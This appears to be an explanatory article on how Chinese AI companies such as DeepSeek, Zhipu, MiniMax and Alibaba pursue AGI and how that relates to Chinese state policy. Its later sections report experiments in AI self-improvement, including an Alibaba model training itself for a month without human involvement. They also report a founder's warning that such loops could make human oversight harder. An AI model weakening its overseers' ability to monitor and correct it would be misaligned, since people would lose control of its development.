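# AGI ambitions of Chinese AI companies and their relation to state strategy

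## The companies, the state and the word AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks, rather than at a single job such as recognising faces. Several Chinese companies have made it their stated goal. DeepSeek and Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, say so most plainly, and leaders at Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba have spoken of the same aim. China's government published a plan in 2017 to make the country a global leader in AI by 2030, and it holds wide powers over all of these companies. Observers disagree about how the companies' ambitions relate to the state's. The question also matters in the United States, where people who argue for building AI faster, or for slowing down, often base their case on what they believe the Chinese government wants.

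### Six companies

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer model. The fund's co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, started buying Nvidia chips in bulk for an AI project before the United States restricted their sale to China, and in July 2023 the project became a separate company. DeepSeek still has only about 400 employees. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, set off an 18% fall in Nvidia's share price and made the company famous outside China.

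Computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing started Zhipu in 2019. The company makes the GLM models. It is known as Zhipu in China and Z.ai abroad, and it used the name Knowledge Atlas Technology in its stock exchange filings until the summer of 2026. On 8 January 2026 it listed in Hong Kong and raised about HK$4.35 billion. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu, described the listing as the world's first stock market flotation of a large AI model developer.

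The Shanghai company MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong one day later. Researchers from SenseTime, a company known for facial recognition, founded MiniMax in December 2021. It earns much of its money from consumer products such as Talkie, an app for chatting with invented characters, and the video generator Hailuo.

Moonshot is a Beijing start-up that Yang Zhilin, formerly of Google Brain and Meta, founded with two schoolfriends in March 2023. It makes the Kimi chatbot. Its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), more than any earlier openly published model.

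Alibaba, the e-commerce group from Hangzhou, makes the Qwen models and runs a large cloud-computing business. It also owns stakes in three of its competitors, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax.

ByteDance, based in Beijing, owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, and has about 120,000 employees. It set up an AI team called Seed in 2023. Its chatbot Doubao had 330 million users by May 2026.

These six are among dozens of Chinese companies that make competitive models. The field includes the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. State-backed media put the number of Chinese models at more than 1,500 in 2025. By contrast, the business writer Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American contest to build the world's most capable models is largely between Anthropic,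 OpenAI and Google.

Some people in China are unhappy with the crowd of AI companies. The Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke reports in *China’s AI Dragons Must Survive ‘Involution’ to Conquer the World* that the head of the search company Baidu complained of a "significant waste of resources", and that President Xi Jinping has questioned whether every province needs to develop AI. "Involution" is Chinese slang for working ever harder for ever smaller rewards. It is hard to see a single national AGI project in this scramble. But a government that wanted many bets on AGI might tolerate a similar scramble, so the number of companies does not settle whether the state is pursuing it.

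### What "private" means in China

All six companies are private in the sense that the state does not own them, though Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax are publicly listed. A Chinese company that the state does not own can still have state shareholders and state customers, licences to obtain and officials to satisfy, so it may be less distant from government than an American reader would assume from the word "private".

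Zhipu's backers include several local government funds alongside Alibaba and Tencent, and according to The Edge Singapore, that support helped it win contracts from state-owned customers. In May 2025 it signed a deal worth 61 million yuan for city projects in Hangzhou. In 2021 a state fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, and a government official with a background in propaganda joined the subsidiary's board. A small stake like this that carries special rights is called a "golden share". The fund's parent bodies are the finance ministry and the internet regulator, so one of ByteDance's regulators indirectly owns part of the subsidiary.

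Licences matter even to well-funded companies. In June 2026 Zhipu proposed to sell shares in Shanghai as well, to raise 15 billion yuan. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026) makes the sale conditional on approval from the securities regulator and the Shanghai exchange. The directors, writing for readers who could reject the proposal, present the listing as "actively responding to national development strategies". Such language is customary in Chinese filings and proves little about motive, since the directors also give the ordinary reason of access to more capital.

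Officials also intervene in companies directly. Some of the best-known cases come from the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, described in a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, at the last minute. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi straight after it listed in the United States. DeepSeek received milder attention in 2025. According to press reports cited by Carnegie, the authorities of Zhejiang province began to screen investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and some employees gave up their passports. DeepSeek had not yet taken any outside investment, so any hold the province had on it did not come from owning shares.

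Companies also influence state policy, at least on the details. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and of everything their models produced. No developer could have met that standard. Chinese scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much softer. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, is impatient with foreigners who attribute everything in the industry to government subsidies. He told Thorbecke that the low prices outsiders find suspicious are part of a process the industry is going through, and Thorbecke largely agrees that fierce competition explains them.

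### Who in the state can do what

Several bodies share authority over AI, and they compete with one another for it.

The Politburo, the two dozen or so most senior leaders of the Communist Party, sets the line that everyone below has to follow, though it doesn't issue licences or fines itself. Xi warned at one of its study sessions in April 2025 that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

The State Council, China's cabinet, publishes the national programmes, including the 2017 plan and the August 2025 blueprint for AI+ (or AI Plus), which is meant to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. Such programmes often work more as signals than as orders. Before the blueprint existed, Carnegie called AI+ "a policy meme", a slogan that showed provinces, state companies and ministries what kind of project would find favour. Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, responded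 with a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. For AI companies, such a programme suddenly brings customers and local subsidies.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, drafts the five-year plans, steers public investment and houses the office that reviews foreign investments for national security. It can therefore encourage projects or hinder deals. In 2023 it was the second body to sign the generative AI rules, after the internet regulator. Signing order reflects rank in Chinese government, and Carnegie reads the NDRC's position as a sign that growth had become more important again relative to control. The NDRC has also promised to prevent "disorderly competition" in AI.

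The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses telecommunications and many internet services, writes technical standards, and runs industrial policy for chips, software and robots. The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls. If a technology is on its restricted list, a company needs a licence to transfer it abroad, so the ministry has a say when a foreign buyer wants a Chinese company or its know-how.

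The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has the most direct power over companies' products. Developers must file their public AI services with it. It registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before, and its teams test how models respond to politically sensitive questions. Since September 2025 it has required companies to label AI-generated content. Its main concern has always been what Chinese people read and see. The CAC can therefore delay a chatbot because of what it might tell users about Taiwan, without taking a position on whether the company should be trying to build AGI.

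The Ministry of Science and Technology led the work on the 2017 plan but has since lost influence to the CAC. The China Securities Regulatory Commission decides who may sell shares on the mainland. Provincial and city governments, which rank below all of these bodies, invest in AI companies and buy from them. They also supervise the companies, as they have done with DeepSeek.

The pressure from these bodies has varied. Carnegie's history describes loose rules between 2017 and early 2020, then the crackdown, then a thaw after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and Chinese companies turned out to be well behind. In its account, leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is doing well, and relax it when they feel weak. DeepSeek's success broke the pattern because it restored confidence while the economy was poor. The theory rests on only a few swings in under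 ten years, so I would not rely on it heavily as a forecast. If it is roughly right, though, a Chinese company that came visibly close to AGI should expect closer supervision.

### AGI in English and in Chinese

People define AGI differently. Thorbecke describes it as computer systems with humanlike cognition. Others would apply the term to a system that can do most office work, or reserve it for one that can learn a new trade on its own, as a person does. Two founders who promise AGI may therefore mean different systems, and a forecast that it is two years away means little unless the forecaster defines it. Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI, meaning AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field.

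The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), is itself ambiguous. *Rengong zhineng* is the ordinary term for artificial intelligence. *Tongyong* means "general" or "all-purpose", and Chinese speakers also use it for general-purpose models that are already on sale. A translator can therefore render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", a goal that may change the world, or as "general-purpose AI", which describes any capable chatbot.

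English texts about Zhipu differ in how they use the terms "AGI" and "general-purpose AI". Linklaters wrote that the company develops general-purpose models "toward the ultimate goal" of AGI. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), an article on the same listing, describes the company's core business as "general-purpose artificial intelligence foundation models" and does not mention AGI as a goal in its account of the listing. China Daily (2026), a state-owned newspaper, reported that 70% of the money raised would go to research on "general-purpose AI large models". These descriptions are compatible, since Zhipu sells general-purpose models now and hopes they will lead to AGI. The Chinese phrase that covers both meanings also appears in the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national development plan for 2026 to 2030, and readers cannot tell from the phrase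 alone which meaning the drafters intended.

Three technical terms come up whenever people argue about these companies:

- **Open weights.** A developer publishes a model's trained parameters, also called its weights, so that anyone with suitable machines can run the model and adapt it. The developer cannot take it back afterwards. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot all release models this way, usually without the training data.
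- **API access.** The model stays on its maker's servers and customers use it over the internet. The maker can charge for each use, watch for abuse and cut a customer off. Many companies offer the same model both ways.
- **Compute.** This is the supply of chips and computing time for training and running models. Zhipu ran so short of it in February 2026 that it restricted new sign-ups.

### For the state, beside it or in spite of it

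There are three main views on whether these companies pursue AGI for the Chinese state, alongside it or in spite of it. The founders say they chose the goal themselves, out of scientific ambition or a belief about where the technology is going. Zhang says AGI has been Zhipu's mission since 2019, and Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* (2025) reports that he aims to make the company China's version of OpenAI. The second view is that AGI is a central aim of Beijing's strategy and that the companies are among its instruments. The third is that Beijing puts adoption first, meaning the spread of existing AI into factories, offices and public services. Gul takes this view, contrasting American "moonshot attempts" at AGI with a Chinese concern with practical uses.

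The founders' account is about what the companies want and the other two are about what Beijing wants, so Liang or Zhang could be sincere whichever view of Beijing is right. The two views of Beijing are harder to combine, but the evidence often fits both. Zhipu, for example, plans to put 12 of the 15 billion yuan of its Shanghai money into its general-purpose models. Its directors justify the spending with a "generational leap in model capabilities" and, in the same sentence, with the large-scale use of AI in the real economy.

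## DeepSeek's aim of building AGI before chasing revenue

Liang Wenfeng has explained DeepSeek's purpose at length three times. He gave interviews to Waves (暗涌), a Chinese business publication, in May 2023 and July 2024. He otherwise avoids the press, as Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* noted when R1 made the company famous. In May 2026 he apparently spoke to investors for about four hours in a private meeting, and a transcript leaked in July. On all three occasions he put AGI first and revenue second, though how he pays for that work changed over those three years.

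### The Waves interviews

In the earlier interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Yu (于, 2023) asked Liang whether his new company would train a general model or one for finance. "We're going to do AGI," he answered. He thought large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text, were probably a necessary step. He conjectured that human thinking may consist of putting language together, so something like human intelligence could emerge from a machine that has mastered language. He said DeepSeek would do research, out of curiosity, and leave applications to others. When Yu pressed him for a business case, he said there probably wasn't one, because basic research earns too little.

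Liang had talked to venture capital firms and found them a poor fit because they eventually need to sell their stakes and so want products early. High-Flyer therefore funded DeepSeek itself. It already owned a computing centre that had cost about 1 billion yuan, and Liang said it could also redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year.

DeepSeek had already started a price war by the time of the July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates and annotates. Its V2 model cost 1 yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), about one-seventieth the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba and others cut their prices in response. Liang said he hadn't meant to provoke anyone. He said he had priced the service slightly above cost and that selling cloud services was never the main goal.

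Liang also cited AGI as the reason for a technical choice. Most Chinese companies copied the structure of Llama, Meta's openly published model, which made sense if they wanted a product quickly. DeepSeek redesigned attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words bear on the next one, and cut its memory use to between 5 and 13% of the usual level. Liang reasoned that a company with limited resources has to get more capability out of each chip to reach AGI.

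Liang emphasised a national motive more strongly than before. He said Chinese companies had spent thirty years waiting for others to invent things and then making money from applications, and that a richer China ought to contribute. His argument was patriotic, but he was criticising Chinese business habits rather than endorsing a government plan. He thought the country had enough capital for original research but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people. He also said he had no plans to raise money in the short term, though within two years he was asking investors for 50 billion yuan.

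### How reliable the leaked transcript is

The leaked text is dated 20 May 2026 and spread as a PDF through WeChat groups. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published it as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026). Huxiu warned that it had not been able to check a recording, that speech-recognition software had produced the transcript, and that an AI system had tidied it up without separating the speakers. Names and numbers might be wrong.

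A fuller version, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* ("full record of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting"), labels the speakers and blanks out a rival's name where Huxiu's text has Zhipu. Momentum Works, which publishes a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated only some of the questions and answers into English. It omitted most of Liang's opening talk, including his fullest account of the path to AGI.

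Some transcription errors affect the meaning. An investor asks about catching up with something transcribed as "MILES" and "MIS". Momentum Works says these are the name of DeepSeek's own training software, but that doesn't fit well with a question about catching up. The transcription software more likely misheard "Mythos", the name of an Anthropic model. "Office", in the same exchange, also looks like a mishearing of "Opus", another Anthropic model.

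Still, the main arguments closely match what Liang told Waves, down to the absence of performance targets for staff. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that he was furious about the leak and paused a funding round, which also supports the transcript's authenticity. The transcript is therefore decent evidence for positions Liang repeats and explains, but its individual names and numbers are unreliable.

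### From written reasoning to robots

Liang told the investors that AI already outperforms people when someone states a problem clearly and supplies all the context, but he conceded that people can rarely do this. Everyone at the meeting, for example, was drawing on decades of experience that no one could type into a chatbot. The claim is hard to test, since its defenders can blame any failure on missing context.

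Liang described progress as a staircase in which every step rests on the ones below, with language models as the base. The step for 2025 was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In Liang's view, models using this method surpassed the best people in olympiad mathematics and programming, but the method then reached its limit without producing AGI. The step for 2026 is agents, models that carry out a task through many actions, such as searching, running code and correcting mistakes. He expects agents to reach a limit too, when they have solved every problem within their range but still cannot replace an employee.

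He thinks they lack continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training. His example is a new recruit who spends two months getting to know the company. After that, the boss can say "ask Xiao Wang to come over", and the recruit knows who Wang is. A model needs someone to explain who Wang is, what his job is, where to find him and what to be careful about when approaching him. According to TechNode's summary of the transcript, users generally have to provide the context again for each task. A model that could learn on the job for two months could take over the recruit's work.

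Liang puts this problem ahead of the rest partly because a solution would speed up all of DeepSeek's other research. He called the search for one a lucky dip that anyone at the company can try, because it takes ideas and very few chips. That suits a company short of computing power, though it doesn't make success more likely. He admitted that nobody in the world had found a method that works well, and that DeepSeek had several promising ideas but hadn't got any of them to work. He gave no date for AGI, but said he wouldn't call a model "next-generation" unless it could learn continually, and that until then DeepSeek could only make its models cheaper, faster and somewhat better.

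Liang expects that, after continual learning, models will help build their successors. He argued that a model that can keep learning could do whatever people do, including AI research. DeepSeek already works towards this in a small way. Many people at the company think each new model should be useful mainly to DeepSeek itself, so that the next one arrives sooner, and only secondarily to customers. This is one reason the company gives coding agents priority over other products.

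Liang called this stage a singularity, then took the word back and said the process would be long and gradual. When an investor asked whether that meant there was no critical point, Liang agreed there was none but said progress would be non-linear, because AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose the first model takes twelve months to build, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by a quarter. The next three models then take nine months, a little under seven, and about five. All four arrive in about 33 months instead of 48, and no single release marks a sudden change. But if the time kept shrinking by a quarter forever, an unlimited number of models would arrive before month 48, which would be a singularity. Liang didn't explain what would prevent this. The most likely limit is that experiments need chips and take time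 to run, however clever the researcher.

Liang wants DeepSeek to work on robots last. He thinks they are unavoidable in the long run, because most of what people need in daily life has nothing to do with a computer, and he imagines machines that do housework and look after the elderly. But building them now takes enormous amounts of data and manual work, and he would rather wait until AI can do most of it. He presented this order as the most comfortable one for his staff, who wouldn't have to work overtime, and said that other companies might reasonably choose differently. 金融界's *新股消息* (2026) reports that one of DeepSeek's funds has nonetheless invested about 141 million yuan in the share sale of Unitree, a Chinese robot maker.

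The transcript probably garbles Liang's remark about general intelligence. In the translation by Momentum Works, he tells an investor that "general intelligence becomes easy" once models can learn continually, and that building it by hand today would be tiring and bitter. He had said nearly the same about robots earlier in the meeting. The Chinese terms for "general intelligence" and "embodied intelligence" (AI with a body) differ only in their first two characters, and the passage makes more sense if he was talking about robots throughout. If so, he promised the investors less than the English text suggests.

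### What DeepSeek leaves to others

Liang said that DeepSeek works only on the "main line" of intelligence, and he ruled out 3D and video generation. When OpenAI released its video model Sora, Chinese companies large and small rushed to build their own, and the small ones later gave up. Liang agreed that video is a good business, but he doesn't think it makes models more intelligent, and he said that DeepSeek wouldn't take something up for business reasons alone.

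He also rejected world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings change, though less firmly. He found the term vague and said only that they didn't matter at this stage. He said later versions of the V4 model would handle images and sound, which he compared to web search as a component that products need. Products for particular industries, such as finance or medicine, come after coding and a general-purpose agent, and he hadn't yet worked out what business model would suit China.

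All this follows from the conjecture about language that Liang described in 2023, which could be wrong. One investor pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce language, and asked whether AI wouldn't eventually need some model of the physical world. Liang answered that it would need bodies in the end. The only reason he gave for why understanding the physical world could wait was that he had seen no limit to what larger language models can do.

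### Ten months to pay for a server

Liang said he prices API access to DeepSeek's models so that a new server earns back its cost in about ten months. He called this a reasonable profit of roughly six times the cost.

A server that costs 3 million yuan and earns 300,000 yuan a month after running costs would pay for itself in ten months. Liang told the investors to write off Nvidia hardware over five years and Huawei hardware over at most three. He also said that costs at companies such as Alibaba or Tencent would be several times higher than DeepSeek's. The table uses a figure of four times and holds prices and traffic constant.

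| Hardware needed for the same traffic | Cost | Time to earn it back | Earnings over its life |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, five-year life | 3 million yuan | 10 months | 18 million yuan (6 times cost) |
| DeepSeek, three-year life | 3 million yuan | 10 months | 10.8 million yuan (3.6 times cost) |
| Rival with four times the cost, five-year life | 12 million yuan | 40 months | 18 million yuan (1.5 times cost) |

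Liang's "six times" is consistent with a server that lasts five years. The server would earn six times its cost over that period, so the profit would be five times the cost, far above the small margin he described to Waves in 2024. During the meeting, someone typed that a ten-month payback was too profitable, and Liang agreed that there was room to cut. DeepSeek had already estimated a large margin in February 2025, when an analysis cited by ChinaTalk put the theoretical profit on R1's API at 545%.

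Liang does seem to be giving up revenue. He believed that doubling the price would hardly reduce use and would nearly double revenue. He also recalled launching a model at a high price for fear of too much demand, then cutting the price to a quarter, which staff cheered in the company's group chat. But the low price also helps DeepSeek commercially. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so any company can run its models and sell access. Liang said outsiders can't make money at his price because they can't match his costs. If he charged far more, they could undercut him.

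He generalised this into what he calls restraint. Liang imagined AI making up 20% of the world economy and one company trying to take 5% of the economy for itself. He argued that a rival content with 1% would beat that company, and might then lose to another that wanted only 0.1%. The undercutting stops only when a company takes so little that it can't survive. He thinks OpenAI's ambitions expose it to this kind of competition. The argument describes ordinary price competition, and it holds only if the cheaper company's models are about as good. Liang assumes they will be, and expects model companies to end up differing mainly in cost and in how early they get there.

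He described revenue as a by-product of research. He compared today's business to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon, and said DeepSeek would pick up seeds in its path but not stop for them. A few people look after the API, with no sales staff or customer service. He thought the API might still bring in a few hundred million dollars in 2026, and that about a billion a year would cover all the company's costs, including research. If technical progress stopped, DeepSeek would put all its effort into selling API access, which he thought would be enough to support a listed company.

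### Words and conduct

DeepSeek's funding history is the best evidence that Liang means what he says. The company had no outside investors until 2026. The hedge fund High-Flyer funded it for about three years, and when Liang did turn to investors, he put in 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself. A founder who wanted a quick return could have sold shares at a high price right after R1. But Liang had other reasons to wait. High-Flyer was rich enough to fund DeepSeek, and doing without investors let him keep control of decisions.

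DeepSeek has also neglected ordinary users. R1 brought it a surge of users around the Chinese New Year of 2025, but it didn't try to build an app to rival those of ByteDance or Tencent. Liang told the investors that at one point the company had barely wanted to keep the service going, but the users "couldn't be driven away". He admitted that many of its products remain unfinished. A chip shortage may also explain some of this, since free users take up chips that researchers want. A company with too few chips might have neglected those users whatever its founder believed about AGI.

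The research culture is harder to check, because most of the evidence comes from Liang. He said that assigned work should take up no more than half of anyone's time. Staff can spend the rest on whatever interests them, without targets and usually without overtime. Two years earlier, he had told Waves that the new attention mechanism began as a young researcher's own idea, and that DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months making it work.

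According to the same transcript, half of the company's core researchers were labelling data, preparing examples by hand for models to learn from. Liang also said he was already introducing departments, some with a proper hierarchy, because many things could no longer move forward without them. With these changes, the free half of the week may continue in some parts of the company and end in others.

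### What the investors were buying

Liang was speaking to potential investors in May 2026, Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post. A founder with modest sales has an obvious reason to tell investors that sales don't matter yet and that the eventual reward will be enormous. Liang was still making a pitch, though presumably not to the public, since the host asked listeners not to pass on sensitive details such as chip numbers. However, he had said much the same in 2023, when it put investors off. His reassurance about API sales and a listed company sounds the most tailored to his audience.

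The listing itself is a more serious reason for doubt. Liang opened the meeting by saying that the founders had never set out to take the company public. By July, according to 信報財經新聞's *DeepSeek據報已籌備A股IPO 最快今年申請上市* (2026), DeepSeek was preparing to do so in mainland China, with trading to begin in 2027. Liang reportedly delayed the plan after the leak, but in September the company hired a stockbroker for the listing, and AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026) reported that it was about to hire a partner at a venture capital firm as its first chief financial officer. In October it raised another $15 billion, nearly twice its original target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

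Liang would say that outside money serves AGI. He told the investors that DeepSeek's only core interest was to keep its team together, and that it was certain to succeed if nobody left. Share options help keep staff, and they are worth more to staff once there is a market for the shares. In September 金融界 reported that ByteDance, Xiaomi and others had hired away some of DeepSeek's researchers. Liang also rejected a comparison with Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, because he thought Bell Labs had no need to sell anything. He said the government won't give DeepSeek "a single cent", so it does need to sell things.

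The Shanghai exchange's rules make it easier for Liang to keep putting research first, at least for a while. 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) describes guidance from June 2026 that lets AI model companies list without making a profit. An applicant must have made a breakthrough in a key technology or led a national AI project, and must have at least one model in large-scale use. It must also disclose how many users it has and how heavily they use its models. A listed DeepSeek could therefore keep losing money, but it would have to publish these usage figures, which Liang has told investors he doesn't much care about.

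## Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba and others on AGI

Some of Liang's competitors now put AGI ahead of revenue almost as firmly as he does. The founders of MiniMax and Zhipu each wrote to their staff about it one day apart in July 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, describing AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence.

### Tang Jie and the "Touch High" plan

Tang Jie, the Tsinghua computer scientist who co-founded Zhipu, circulated his letter on 11 July under the title *巨浪已来* ("The giant wave is here"). He addressed it to Zhipu's staff and to anyone who cares about the future of AI. He describes the company's history as a series of unfashionable bets that paid off. He says GLM-130B, an early Zhipu model, came a year and a half before ChatGPT, but it was released in August 2022, less than four months before ChatGPT.

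Tang's idea of AGI is close to what others call superintelligence. He defines AGI as "the aggregation of all human intelligence" (translated by Jiang, 2026, in *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*). His only test is whether it can produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. An AI that could do every office job in China, which many people would count as AGI, would fail this test, as would nearly every human.

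Zhipu will spend two years on what Tang calls the "Touch High" plan (摸高, reaching up to touch as high as possible). He did not say what the whole plan would cost, but said the company would not chase short-term income from applications. Three of the plan's four parts are about making models more capable. The other is safety, which Tang said he most wanted to emphasise.

Tang starts with long tasks, for which he wants a model that can plan and carry out work over weeks, months or even years, whereas a chatbot answers a question in seconds. His example is a model that has learned to search software for security holes the way a leading expert would, and can do so without stopping. Zhipu plans a new kind of memory so that a model can learn, work and take notes throughout a project. Given a goal such as designing a new cancer drug, the model would divide it into thousands of smaller jobs.

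Long tasks are difficult because mistakes add up. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time. If it can't detect its mistakes, it will finish the project without an error only about 37% of the time. A model for long tasks therefore has to check its own work, and Tang thinks the best models are only beginning to do this.

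The plan also includes systems of autonomous agents. Tang imagines thousands of them, with different skills and "personalities", debating, reviewing each other's code and deciding how to allocate resources. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* translates his term for them as "digital employees". People in the industry already talk about one-person companies in which AI does most of the work, but Tang expects companies with no people at all.

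Finally, Tang wants models to train themselves. He believes that good human-written material is running out and that computing power can replace it. In self-play, one model might set programming problems while another tries to solve them, and both learn from the results. This works well when a computer can check the answer, for example by running a program. It is much harder to apply to Tang's cancer drug, because two models can't establish on their own whether a molecule cures patients. Tang would also let a system rewrite its own code inside a sealed test environment, so that progress no longer depends on how fast engineers work.

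### Where Tang and Liang disagree

Tang and Liang disagree about continual learning, which Liang considers the main unsolved problem. Tang wrote that memory, continual learning and self-checking once seemed to require a completely new approach, but that ordinary progress was gradually solving them. Models can now read very long documents and look things up, which comes close to memory. Developers also release new versions so often that, in his view, the releases come close to continual learning.

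As Liang's example of the new recruit shows, even a model that its maker updates every month starts its first day at a company without information such as who Xiao Wang is, so someone has to give it notes. If notes are enough, Tang is right and a model with a long memory for text can do the recruit's job. But frequent releases won't help, and Liang is right, if much of the job consists of skills that nobody can write down.

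Tang also expects AI to go well beyond AGI, to self-awareness, emotion and eventually consciousness. For the step to superintelligence he relies on a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*. In his summary, if the number of human-level AI systems grew tenfold every year, there would be 100 million after five years. They would share what they learned freely, and as a group they would amount to a superintelligence even if no single one was cleverer than a person. Tenfold growth for five years is a factor of 100,000, so the forecast starts from only 1,000 systems. It also depends heavily on the growth rate, since if the number tripled each year instead, it would reach only about 243,000.

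Tang ends his letter by calling anything short of the summit a failure. Chief executive Zhang Peng's aim of making Zhipu China's version of OpenAI was modest by comparison, since it meant catching up with an existing company.

### Zhipu's "smallest loop"

On 17 September, Tang returned to self-training in a post about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next. He said Zhipu was still far from achieving this but already had the smallest possible version of the loop. According to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), an AI agent spent two weeks improving the software that runs GLM-5.3-Flash for customers and roughly tripled the work it could handle. People still set the goals, built the test environment and reviewed every risky change.

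Tang writes that such agents can usually write the code but get stuck because they often can't tell why a change has made things worse. If an agent learns only that the system has become 20% slower, it doesn't know where to look, and a full test takes hours. Zhipu's engineers therefore built small, quick checks that show whether a calculation is correct, which steps take the most time, and which of several options is fastest under given conditions. Using these checks, the agent found out why data transfers weren't running alongside other work, and its fix cut the overhead from more than 30% to less than 1%.

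Running a model faster doesn't make it more intelligent, though it can speed up research indirectly. If half the time spent on a new model goes into generating practice data with the old one, making that half three times faster would shorten the project by a third, provided nothing else changes. That would be useful but far from a runaway process. It is also unclear how much the model was improving itself. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service, reported that GLM-5.3 powered the agent that did most of the work, so one model was largely tuning the software for another. Engineers also had to design the checks, and the loop will need people until models can do that too.

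Zhipu had raised 33.5 billion yuan the week before Tang's post and earmarked 60% of it, about 20 billion, for recursive self-improvement. Each GLM model is supposed to produce training data for its successor, build the practice tasks and improve the computing systems. By November, Tang was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it could make human oversight harder (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*).

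### Yan Junjie's pledge

*MiniMax创始人闫俊杰发全员信* (杨, 2026) prints the full text of a much shorter letter by Yan Junjie, the founder and chief executive of MiniMax. Yan told staff on 10 July that he would take no pay from that day until MiniMax achieved AGI. He also promised to give away, over the next four years, shares of his own equal to 5% of the company. Four-fifths of them will go to long-serving staff and the rest to a fund for open-source developers.

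Yan didn't say what he meant by AGI, how MiniMax would build it or when. His pledge therefore has no clear end point, and he could one day declare it met. He reassured staff that people working in the industry know better than anyone how fast the technology is moving, and that outside noise wouldn't change the company's direction. MiniMax raised HK$16 billion the same day and planned to spend 80% of it on AI infrastructure and developing its models.

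Yan promised to give up far more in shares than in salary. He earned US$241,000 in 2025, according to 金融界's *MiniMax完成160亿港币融资，CEO宣布AGI实现前零薪酬* (2026). At the previous day's closing price, the 5% of MiniMax he promised was worth about HK$4.7 billion, roughly 2,500 times as much. Most of it will go to employees MiniMax needs to keep, whose existing shares give them less reason to stay as the price falls. Although the gift is expensive for Yan, it helps the company whether or not he expects to build AGI.

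### Eddie Wu and superintelligence

Eddie Wu gave his best-known speech on AGI at Alibaba's annual cloud-computing conference in Hangzhou in September 2025. He defined AGI as a system with the general cognitive abilities of a person, said that its arrival was now certain, and hoped it would free people from 80% of their everyday work. He called AGI only the beginning and said the next goal was artificial superintelligence (ASI), which could improve itself and solve problems that people can't.

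Wu described three stages. In the first, AI learns from what people have written. In the second, which he believed the industry had reached, it uses tools and writes code to complete tasks for them. In the third, it improves itself and surpasses people. Wu thought this last stage would require AI to learn directly from raw data about the world, because human knowledge is a summary that leaves a lot out. He gave the example of self-driving cars, where engineers had made limited progress by writing rules and newer systems learn directly from camera footage.

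A year later, Wu was more specific about how to reach that last stage, superintelligence. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) reports that he now names recursive self-improvement as the route. A model finds its own weaknesses, designs experiments, builds the training data, judges the results, and then starts again. Alibaba said its Qwen3.8-Max model had done this for more than a month without human involvement, completing 33 useful rounds. The model's score on Artificial Analysis, an index that combines many tests, rose from 40 to 45.

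This is a bolder claim than Tang's, because the model worked on its own training rather than on the software that runs it. But Alibaba attributes the five points to self-improvement and other training techniques, and doesn't separate their effects. The company also reported that the model had redesigned part of a chip over more than 60 hours and made it 42% smaller. That was a well-defined engineering problem with a measurable result, like the tasks Zhipu gave its agent.

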